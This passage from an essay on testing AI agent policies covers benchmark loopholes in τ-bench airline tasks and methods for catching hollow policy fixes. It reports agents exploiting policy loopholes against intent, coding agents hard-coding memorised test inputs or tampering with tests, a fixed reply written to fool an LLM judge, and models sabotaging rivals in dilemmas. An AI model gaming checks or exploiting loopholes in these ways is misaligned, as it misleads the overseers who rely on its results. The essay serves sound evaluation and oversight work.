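Two tasks in τ²-bench depend on this question. In task 32, Ivan Rossi has a basic economy booking from Newark to Los Angeles via Miami and wants a nonstop flight. He doesn't ask for an upgrade but would accept one. In the answer key, the agent upgrades the booking and then changes the flights. All three models noticed this option, but Kimi concluded that the ban on changes would still apply after an upgrade. Each model had one run in which it combined the upgrade and the new flight in a single tool call. Those runs reached the expected final state but scored zero because the key required two calls. One of the 12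 runs passed.

In task 45, a customer with a family emergency wants a refund, then a later flight, then insurance. This customer doesn't ask for an upgrade either, but here the correct answer in the key is to refuse everything. GPT-5 and Kimi each tried the upgrade once and failed the task for it, which accounts for two of the six failures. In three others, Mistral stated a restriction correctly and then broke it.

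Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 also found the upgrade route. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* praised this as an "insightful (and legitimate)" solution. But its system card, a longer report on the model's abilities and safety, described the model as exploiting loopholes even when this conflicted with "the apparent intent" of the policy.

The system card also reports that the model stopped using the loopholes when the policy stated that it was meant to prevent modifications by any route. Anthropic gives no figures for this test, but the result suggests that clearer wording can change an agent's behaviour.

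### The revisions in τ³-bench

Sierra released the next version of the benchmark, τ³-bench, on 18 March 2026, according to Barres, one of its creators. Cao compared its files with those of τ²-bench and found that 29 of the 50 airline tasks had changed, including all seven affected ones, but neither policy file had changed at all.

Cao calculates that 29 tasks chosen at random would include all seven only 1.6% of the time, and takes the overlap as support for the audit. The support is weaker than this figure suggests, because auditors and maintainers are both likely to look at tasks that agents fail.

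The maintainers edited the customers' instructions and the expected answers. Rossi now asks for the upgrade and then, separately, for the flight change, while the customer in task 45 refuses any upgrade. Cao objects that the benchmark therefore treats the workaround as allowed in one task and forbidden in the other, under the same clause.

The answers are opposite, but they don't contradict each other, because an agent shouldn't upgrade a customer who refuses. The table compares them with three rules that the airline might have intended:

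| Possible rule | Customer asks to upgrade and then change (task 32) | Customer refuses to upgrade (task 45) | Customer would upgrade but doesn't know it could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| An upgrade never makes a flight change possible | Refuse the change | Refuse the change | Refuse the change |
| An upgrade makes it possible, and agents may suggest one | Upgrade and change | Refuse the change | Suggest the upgrade |
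| An upgrade makes it possible, but only if the customer asks | Upgrade and change | Refuse the change | Refuse the change |
| Expected answer in τ³-bench | Upgrade and change | Refuse the change | Neither task tests this |

The revised tasks exclude the first rule but can't distinguish between the other two. The customer in the last column resembles Rossi before the revision, and is probably more typical of real travellers than someone who already knows the trick. An agent that reads only the policy also can't know that the maintainers have excluded the first rule.

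The compensation test was patched in a similar way. The customer in task 27 now doesn't want to change or cancel, and the expected answer no longer includes a certificate. Cao says this avoids the ambiguity because both readings now lead to the same answer. But if compensation doesn't require a change, the agent could still offer the $150, as in the original answer key. The maintainers seem to have adopted the stricter reading and recorded their decision only in the tests.

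Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* explains that many of the fixes came from outside audits, especially one by Amazon, and from contributors including Anthropic. The fixes were meant to correct wrong answers, resolve ambiguities and grade agents more accurately, and nothing suggests that the maintainers were trying to hide a bad policy. Rewriting the policy could also have forced them to recheck every task that depended on the changed clauses.

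Better grading matters for a benchmark. Anthropic corrected the airline tasks and submitted the fixes to Sierra. On the original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% and the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70%. On the corrected tasks, they scored 87.8% and 77.4%. The corrections covered more than policy loopholes, so the loopholes alone may not explain why the original scores were so close.

The same kind of edit would leave the problem unfixed at a company that tests its agent to find out whether its policy works. Suppose a shop requires approval for refunds above $500 but has no rule about splitting them. In a test, the agent pays an $800 refund as two payments of $400. The company then edits the test so that the customer insists on a single payment, and the agent asks for approval. The agent now passes the test, but the next real customer who is owed $800 may still get two unapproved payments.

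Cao recommends fixing the policy instead, which would cover future tasks as well as current ones. Cao's proposed sentence bars agents from suggesting an upgrade as a way around a restriction unless the customer explicitly asks. This is the third rule in the table, and it fits both of τ³-bench's answers. Anthropic's wording rules out every way of getting a modification, which amounts to the first rule and would require the agent to refuse Rossi. Both wordings remove the ambiguity, so the airline has to decide which rule it wants. Logical analysis can't settle this, because either rule would be valid in a formal language.

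A new sentence can also introduce a new ambiguity. Cao proposes the same condition for cancelling and rebooking, that the customer "explicitly requests it", but then accepts this route in task 29, where the customer's request only implies it. Cao didn't run agents with any of the proposed sentences, so it is unknown whether agents would behave differently with them.

### Reviewers who disagree about the same tasks

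Cao acknowledges that judging whether a competent person could defend an agent's decision is subjective. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such judgements can vary by comparing four reviews of the 50 airline tasks in the original τ-bench from 2024. The reviewers looked for tasks with faulty answers, ambiguous instructions or database errors, a broader search than Cao's.

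| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Of these, also flagged by Kirgis and colleagues | Agreement with Kirgis and colleagues across all 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirgis and colleagues | 25 | | |
| Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon | 24 | 20 | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 80% |

Kirgis and colleagues flagged exactly half of the tasks, so a reviewer who flipped a coin for each one would agree with them about 50% of the time. All three reviewers did much better than that, but even the two human teams disagreed on nine tasks.

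The models received each failed run along with the policy and the answer key. They were told to flag a task only if the agent had complied with the policy, reasonably followed the customer's request and probably failed because of a fault in the benchmark. GPT-5 flagged 23 of the 25 tasks that humans had listed as faulty, plus 12 that were not on the list.

But the human list may also contain mistakes. Amazon's team, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all flagged three tasks that Kirgis and colleagues considered sound. The study counted these flags as errors, but the researchers could equally have missed problems in the tasks. Their list also wasn't fully independent of the models, because they obtained automated flags before checking each task by hand. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark*, a page about the same 50 tasks, lists 24 with known issues, not 25.

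Reviewers can also agree that a task is faulty but disagree about the fault. Kirgis and colleagues flagged several tasks in which the answer key requires compensation without a change or cancellation. They classed these as policy violations, which implies that the policy is clear and the key is wrong. Cao regards the relevant policy clause as ambiguous and the key as one of two defensible readings of it. Correcting the key is enough if Kirgis and colleagues are right, but if Cao is right, the maintainers also need to rewrite the clause.

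These decisions have a large effect on the scores. Kirgis and colleagues measured how often 13 models passed a task in all five attempts. The average rose from 20.8% to 40.0% when they excluded the 25 tasks they had flagged. They developed their criteria for flagging tasks partly by looking at tasks that nearly every agent failed, so some of the increase could come from removing tasks that were difficult but sound.

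A team that treated every flag from GPT-5 as a defect would have edited nine tasks that neither human team had flagged. It would be safer to ask the person responsible for the policy which result they want from the disputed clause. If careful readers disagree about what a clause requires, that is a good reason to clarify it, even if one of them is right.

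## Designing checks that a hollow fix fails

A linter accepts the shop's $10,000 limit, but testing the agent with a few dozen ordinary refund requests would show that it escalates none of them. Such behavioural tests take more work than running a linter, though, and authors can adapt to them too.

### Comparing the old policy with the new one

The most direct test is to give the agent the same requests under the old policy and the new one, then compare its decisions with the right answers. The requests should be held-out scenarios, meaning test situations that the policy's author has not seen. Someone else should write them, because the author could pick only cases that suit the new policy or overlook the same case in both the policy and the test.

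Suppose the supervisor writes 40 requests typical of the shop's and decides that the 12 above $200 need approval. The agent might then produce these results, which are illustrative:

| Policy | Large refunds escalated (of 12) | Small refunds paid directly (of 28) | Correct decisions (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule: "escalate unusual refunds" | 7 | 25 | 32 |
| Hollow fix: escalate above $10,000 | 0 | 28 | 28 |
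| Substantive fix: escalate above $200 | 12 | 28 | 40 |

The hollow fix leaves the shop worse off than the vague rule did. The last column partly hides this, because most requests need no approval and the agent can score 70% by paying everyone. Large and small refunds therefore need separate scores. Scoring only the large ones would give 12 out of 12 to a policy that sent every request to the supervisor.

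*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports a comparison of this kind. Agents worked on risky tasks, first without an organisation's rules and then with the rules in the prompt. Human reviewers found violations in 286 of 300 runs without the rules and 122 of 300 with them. The rules changed what the agents did, even though the prompt still lacked some facts the agents needed to apply them. A vacuous rule would have left the number of violations about the same.

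### The hollow-fix rate

An organisation with many policies can also use held-out tests to find out how often its checker lets a hollow fix through:

hollow-fix rate = fixes that pass the checker but fail the held-out test / all fixes that pass the checker

The formula leaves out fixes that fail the checker, since the checker has already caught those. Suppose 80 of 100 submitted fixes pass the checker, and 16 of those 80 are hollow. A perfect held-out test would give a rate of 16/80, or 20%.

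Real tests make mistakes, partly because an agent can handle the same request differently each time. If a single run gives the wrong verdict on one fix in ten, it will on average fail 14.4 of the 16 hollow fixes and 6.4 of the 64 substantive ones:

(16 × 0.9 + 64 × 0.1) / 80 = 20.8 / 80 = 26%

Running each test three times and taking the majority verdict cuts the chance of a mistake from 10% to 2.8%, if the runs are independent. The expected measured rate is then 22%, close to the true figure. Even a perfect test would leave some doubt, because 80 fixes are a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for 16 failures out of 80 is about 13% to 30%, so a rise from 20% to 25% in the next quarter might be due to chance.

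Agents' scores vary enough between runs to matter. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the variation persisted at temperature 0, which is meant to make a model's output repeatable. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a task on which one set-up seemed to score 0.300 higher than another, but both scored exactly 0.800 in repeated runs.

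Small effects take many repetitions to detect. In the experiment in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), detecting the effect of a model upgrade on one coding task would take about 21 runs of each version. The effect of the $10,000 limit should be much easier to detect, because the limit reverses the right decision on every large refund.

A majority vote is too lenient for a rule that must hold every time. If the agent skips the supervisor in one run out of ten, its policy will still pass a majority vote over three runs 97% of the time. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks in an average attempt but only 15.5% in all five attempts. For large payments, a shop may want to count a scenario as passed only if the agent gets it right in every run.

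Nobody seems to have published a rate of hollow fixes for agent policies. The closest measurements come from programming. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build 30 programs, from a simple file reader to an operating system kernel. The agents could run visible tests of individual features. Held-out tests combined those features, as a real user would. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping results separately, and a held-out test might do both in one query.

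The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the held-out ones. The largest gap was 21 percentage points among programs whose reference version had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points among those above 25,000 lines. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised test inputs. Program length explained only about a fifth of the variation in the gap, so some short programs also had serious problems.

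Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", but the gap doesn't prove that much, because an agent may have tried to make the features work together and failed. The hollow-fix rate has the same weakness. A $200 limit added in good faith would fail a held-out scenario in which a customer claims $190 five times, even though it does most of what the check was meant to achieve. Someone has to read the failures before calling them hollow. The rate can also be too low, because a hollow fix will pass if none of the scenarios tests for the problem.

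Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, avoided this ambiguity by using arithmetic puzzles whose answers a program can check exactly. A model could solve the puzzle or tamper with the test. Of 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini that passed the test, about 1.2% did not solve the puzzle. Like the hollow-fix rate, this figure counts failures only among solutions that passed.

Even such a low rate can cause trouble if other models are trained on the passing solutions. Khalifa and colleagues trained smaller models on the 15,599 solutions, then rewarded them for passing the same kind of test. One model, which had not learned to cheat when trained without the examples, cheated on 96% of puzzles when trained with them. Another of similar size hardly cheated. An organisation that trains its agents on past policy fixes should therefore not select those fixes only because they passed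 the checker.

### Deleting a rule to see what changes

A mutation test alters or deletes a rule to see whether any test result changes. Software engineers developed the method to find weak tests, but it can also find weak rules. On the shop's 40 scenarios, deleting a $200 rule changes 12 of the agent's decisions, but deleting the $10,000 rule changes none, so the $10,000 rule is probably useless. Unlike vacuity detection, which needs formal rules, this method works for policies in ordinary language.

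Random variation can make a useless rule look useful. If the agent departs from its usual decision 5% of the time, two runs of the 40 scenarios under the same policy will differ on about four of them (40 × 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 3.8). The tester should first run the unaltered policy twice to see how many differences arise by chance.

A useful rule can also get a result of zero. A rule that stops all refunds when the payment provider reports a security breach is valuable, but deleting it would change nothing in 40 ordinary requests. Deleting one of two rules that cover the same danger can also change nothing, because the other still prevents it. A tester who gets a zero should ask the author for a realistic case in which the rule matters. That is easy for the breach rule, but for the $10,000 rule the author would have to invent an order five times larger than any the shop has had.

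The usual summary of a mutation test is its score:

mutation score = detected changes / all non-equivalent changes

A change that can't affect behaviour, such as deleting one of two identical rules, is equivalent. Suppose a tester makes ten changes to the refund policy, of which two are equivalent, and the tests detect six of the other eight. The score is 6/8, or 75%.

This score measures the tests, not the policy, so it can hide the rules that a reviewer wants to find. Deleting the $10,000 rule makes no difference in any realistic case, so the deletion counts as equivalent and drops out of the calculation. Because a policy full of vacuous rules could score 100%, the tester should also list the rules whose deletion changed nothing. An author can also raise the score from 6/8 to 6/6 by declaring the two undetected changes equivalent.

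The hollow test from the original refund example is worthless, but it still fails when someone deletes the rule, because it checks only that the rule appears in the file. Comparing the agent's decisions instead of the test reports avoids being misled by such a test.

In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) tried the method on ten systems in which several agents share the work. In an airline's system, for example, one agent answers common questions and is barred from changing seats, which is another agent's job. They altered the systems in 1,084 ways and ran each relevant test three times. Three ordinary kinds of test suite caught only 40% to 56% of the alterations that let an agent make a forbidden tool call.

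Those suites mostly asked the agents to do their normal jobs, so they revealed a missing restriction only if an agent happened to overstep it. A fourth suite, which also tried to make agents break each restriction, caught every case. This was guaranteed, because Kahani and Bagherzadeh counted only the changes that this suite could detect. Their advice still makes sense for the refund agent. Testers need to ask it for an unapproved $300 refund as well as refunds it should pay.

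The main drawback is the number of runs, which reached 29,601 in the study. A shop with ten rules would need 1,200 runs to delete each rule in turn and test 40 scenarios three times, plus the runs for the unaltered policy. An author could also adapt by setting the limit at $1,900, which might change one decision and so avoid a zero. The tester therefore has to check whether the decisions that changed are the ones the rule was meant to change.

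### Examples generated from the rules

Language models can write test cases from a policy. Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Governance for AI*, built a system that extracts rules from policy documents. For some of the rules, it writes requests that an agent should handle without trouble and others meant to provoke a violation. From the rule "escalate refunds above $200", it might produce a request for a $150 refund, and one for $300 from a customer who insists a manager has already agreed.

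These examples can expose a rule that is in the file but has no effect on the agent, perhaps because the software never loads the file or the rule names a tool that doesn't exist. In a small trial, Datla and colleagues added three rules from American health-privacy law to an assistant as filters on its replies. Across 60 prompts, the violation rate fell from 34% to 5%, as judged by a language model. The drop was largest for prompts with disguised requests, from 58% to 8%.

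Examples generated from a rule repeat any mistake in it. The system might use the hollow limit to write a $9,000 request and a $12,000 one, and the agent would handle both as the policy requires. The examples could still help a human reader notice that the shop sells nothing for $12,000.

The method also covers only some rules. Of the 427 rules the system extracted, 50 got examples. The rest either had no clear test or needed other evidence, such as logs and settings. None of the 51 rules from the EU AI Act got examples. An author could exploit this by writing a rule such as "take care with large refunds", which has no clear right answer and so might produce no examples. A report on the tests should list the rules without examples.

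Extraction is cheap, at $3.50 to $6.50 per document, while an experienced person needs five to eight minutes for each rule. But the system sometimes weakened or dropped a rule's qualifications, so a person should read the examples before using them.

### Independent scenarios and rule coverage

*ToolGuardian* recommends four kinds of test for a set of permission rules: mutation tests, rule-coverage tests, scenarios written by independent authors, and formal properties that the most important rules must satisfy. Its own evaluation shows why the scenarios should be independent. The system judged all 20 scenarios correctly, but the researchers had designed them together with the rules, and they acknowledge that the perfect score shows only that the software carries out the rules as intended.

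The scenarios could at least detect a missing rule. When the researchers removed the rules about combinations of actions from one version of the system, it wrongly allowed four workflows. One dangerous combination is reading customer records with one tool and then posting an update to an outside service with another. Each step is acceptable alone, but together they can leak data. However, scenarios written by the same researchers can't reveal a danger that none of them thought of.

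Independent scenarios are the best way to catch a limit that is clear, enforceable and useless, because their author starts from what the shop needs rather than from the text of the rule. They also take a lot of work to build, because every request needs a matching order in a test database. Without one, the agent will stop at "order not found" before any refund rule applies. *PROBE* (2026), which tests travel agents, uses valid routes, dates and budgets for the same reason.

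The independent author may also be too much like the policy's author. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) addresses this with two sets of held-out scenarios, one from the same groups as the development scenarios and one from different groups. A policy that does well only on the first set may be fitted too closely to familiar cases. For the shop, the second set might come from someone who handles complaints at a branch that sells different goods.

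Rule coverage takes less work to measure. It is the number of the policy's rules that apply in at least one scenario. If the 40 requests trigger nine of the ten rules, someone should look at the tenth, which may be the $10,000 limit. *Inverting the Shield* (2026) links every test to the clause it came from, so a reader can see which clauses have no test.

An author can reach full coverage by adding an unrealistic $12,000 request, or by triggering a rule without checking what the agent does next. A more demanding measure counts the rules that testers have made an agent break. *PROBE* reports the share of 20 policies for which its auditor found at least one violation in 50 held-out scenarios. This stops an auditor from getting a high score by finding the same fault 50 times. But it rewards the auditor for finding failures, so a low score could mean either a good agent or a poor auditor.

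### Random review and tests of human oversight

Some hollow fixes can't be detected even from the agent's behaviour. If the policy names "Operations" as the owner, the agent will send its escalations there whether or not anyone reads them. A reviewer can phone Operations and ask who handles them.

Reviewing every fix this way would take too long, but a random sample can reveal a problem quickly. If 16 of 80 fixes are hollow, a sample of 16 has a 98% chance of including at least one. But each author's fix has only a 20% chance of being selected. In the earlier example, a substantive fix became the better choice for the author only when the chance of detection exceeded 29%. By reviewing 20% of fixes at random, the organisation would learn that it has a problem but wouldn't give that author enough reason to change.

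Reviewers also have to recognise a hollow fix. In a blind review for *AgentPolicyForge*, people agreed with the reference labels on 98 of 100 test cases. But the researchers had already discarded cases without a clear verdict, so agreement on ordinary policies would probably be lower. Policy authors can also adapt by preparing a plausible explanation for each number, so it helps if the reviewer asks for something that exists outside the policy, such as last month's list of escalated refunds.

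Human oversight needs testing too. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways to test it under the EU AI Act. A checklist might cover whether the overseer has had training and whether the system has a stop button. An empirical test would have overseers watch the system for a time and measure whether they notice bad outputs and step in when necessary.

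The shop could test its supervisor by mixing ten fake refund requests with obvious signs of fraud into the usual ones. A supervisor who approves everything would satisfy a checklist but fail this test. The supervisor should know that such tests happen but not when, because they might be more alert during a week of announced tests.

Langer and colleagues expect empirical tests to require a lot of money and expertise, and note that results from one workplace may not apply to another. They suggest combining these tests with checklists, for instance by running an empirical test when a checklist gives an unclear result. This would save money but miss many hollow fixes, because a hollow fix usually gets a clear pass. Empirically testing a random sample of the clear passes could catch some of them. Their position paper contains no data, so it can't show how often the two methods would disagree.

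### Language models as judges

Reading hundreds of records of an agent's actions is slow, so testers often give the job to a language model. Its verdicts depend on its instructions. In the *ToolGuardian* experiments, a model judged all 20 scenarios correctly when it had explicit rules, and 15 when it had the same facts about the tools but no rules. A model that judges refund decisions should therefore receive the intended rule, not just a request to decide whether the agent behaved sensibly.

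People can also write text that wins a judge's approval without doing the task. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues entered one fixed reply, unrelated to any of the questions, in a benchmark where a GPT-4 model compared answers. They wrote the reply to make the judge misread the layout of its prompt, and it achieved an adjusted win rate of 86.5%. This particular trick may not work on newer judges.

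A policy author could try a milder tactic, such as writing "We chose this limit after a thorough review of refund risks" above the $10,000 rule. It is unclear whether this sentence would sway a current model, but the judge doesn't need to see it. The tester can show the judge only the customer's request, the agent's actions and the right answer, none of which the policy author wrote.

A judge can also answer its question correctly and still approve poor material. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers tried to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as a chance to sabotage a rival AI. They trained a model on about 10,000 examples in which, according to a judge, the AI had not taken the unethical option. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the AI in the examples also reasoned about its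 values. The judge had checked what the AI did, but the AI's reasons mattered more.

An organisation can test a judge before relying on it by giving it 20 fixes that people have already classified, half of them as hollow. If the judge approves three of the ten hollow fixes, it will probably approve a substantial share of the hollow fixes it sees later. The test takes a few hours of human work, and someone has to repeat it when the model changes. Authors who can query the judge freely can still reword a policy until the judge approves it, so the organisation should limit and record their attempts.

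### When a failed test should block a release

A gate does more harm than a warning when the test is wrong. If a good policy passes each of 40 scenarios 99% of the time, it will pass all 40 in only 67% of attempts (0.99⁴⁰). A gate that required a perfect score would block good policies about a third of the time, and authors would learn to rerun the test.

Repeated attempts also make a hollow fix more likely to pass. A fix with a 10% chance of passing each time has a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰). To prevent this, the organisation can set the number of attempts in advance and keep every result.

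Gates make most sense for serious failures that repeated runs can confirm, such as an unapproved payment above $200. A rule whose deletion changes nothing should produce only a warning, since it may be meant for emergencies. Authors may ignore warnings, so the organisation could require a written answer before release. For an emergency rule, the author would describe the emergency, and someone could then turn that description into a test. This requires more than a click but doesn't force the author to delete a useful rule or invent a number.

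*Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) gives an idea of how much time a large set of gates takes. Paul and Nandy turned parts of the EU AI Act into 43 pass-or-fail tests and tried them on two companies' systems. On an advisory chatbot, the tests found all eight problems that a manual audit had confirmed. The work took 18 hours instead of 72, and people spent 14 of the 18 reviewing the failures. Running the full set before a release added about 45 minutes.

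The comparison can't reveal problems that both the audit and the tests missed. Paul and Nandy warn of "misplaced confidence", because a pass covers only the criteria someone has encoded.

### How much authors should know about the tests

Authors can fairly expect to know the standard they must meet. Without one, they can't plan their work or challenge a bad decision. A vague standard also helps people who want to do as little as possible. Langer and colleagues point out that without a concrete standard, "virtually any implementation could be considered compliant." They add that the uncertainty may be worst for small businesses, which can't afford a compliance department.

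Paul and Nandy publish their thresholds and the reasons for them. The law asks for an "appropriate" level of robustness, which they turn into a minimum pass rate on a set of attacks:

minimum pass rate = max(industry floor, company's claimed rate − tolerated drop)

If the floor is 80% and the company has claimed 95%, with an allowed drop of 5 points, the system must reach 90%. A company could make the test easier by claiming only 85%, which lowers the minimum to 80%. Publishing the claim doesn't prevent this, but it puts the lower figure on record, where customers and auditors can question it.

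Publishing the exact test cases is riskier. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a coding agent repairing a date library that noticed which settings the visible tests used and wrote the program's logic around them. The repair might not work for users with other settings. Similarly, a policy author who knew that the test contained refunds of $600 and $800 could write rules for exactly those amounts.

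Kutasov and colleagues found a similar effect in training. Models trained on dilemmas that closely resembled the test did much better on the test but no better on separate audits of their behaviour. The researchers consider such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer. They then trained models on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. These conversations looked quite different from the test, but they produced the same improvement on it with a small fraction of the training data, and the resulting model also did better on an audit.

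This evidence is about training models, so applying it to policy authors is an inference. It suggests that an organisation should explain a check's purpose in detail but keep some of the test cases secret. The shop could publish the rule that every refund above $200 needs approval, even if the customer splits the claim or says a manager has agreed. It could also publish a few worked examples, the number of runs and the pass mark, and hide only the 40 test requests.

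Secret cases are fair only if they follow from the published standard. Zhao and colleagues designed their held-out tests to add no requirements beyond the written specification, and for each task they supplied a program that passed both sets of tests. A shop can do the same by confirming that at least one sensible policy passes all 40 scenarios. It can also ask a colleague who has read only the standard to predict the right answers. If the colleague gets a scenario wrong, the standard may be unclear, and the shop should clarify it before failing anyone.

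Authors should be able to see a scenario after they have failed it, because the expected answer may be wrong. Once an author has seen a scenario, it is no longer held out and someone has to replace it. Without replacements, a pool of 40 that loses four scenarios after each failed attempt would run out after ten. The shop could make the pool last longer by reporting only that the agent "failed on large refunds", but authors would then find the result harder to understand and appeal.

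A small shop may have nobody to maintain such a pool. It could still ask the supervisor to write ten requests and store them outside the project folder, where a coding agent that edits the policy can't read them.
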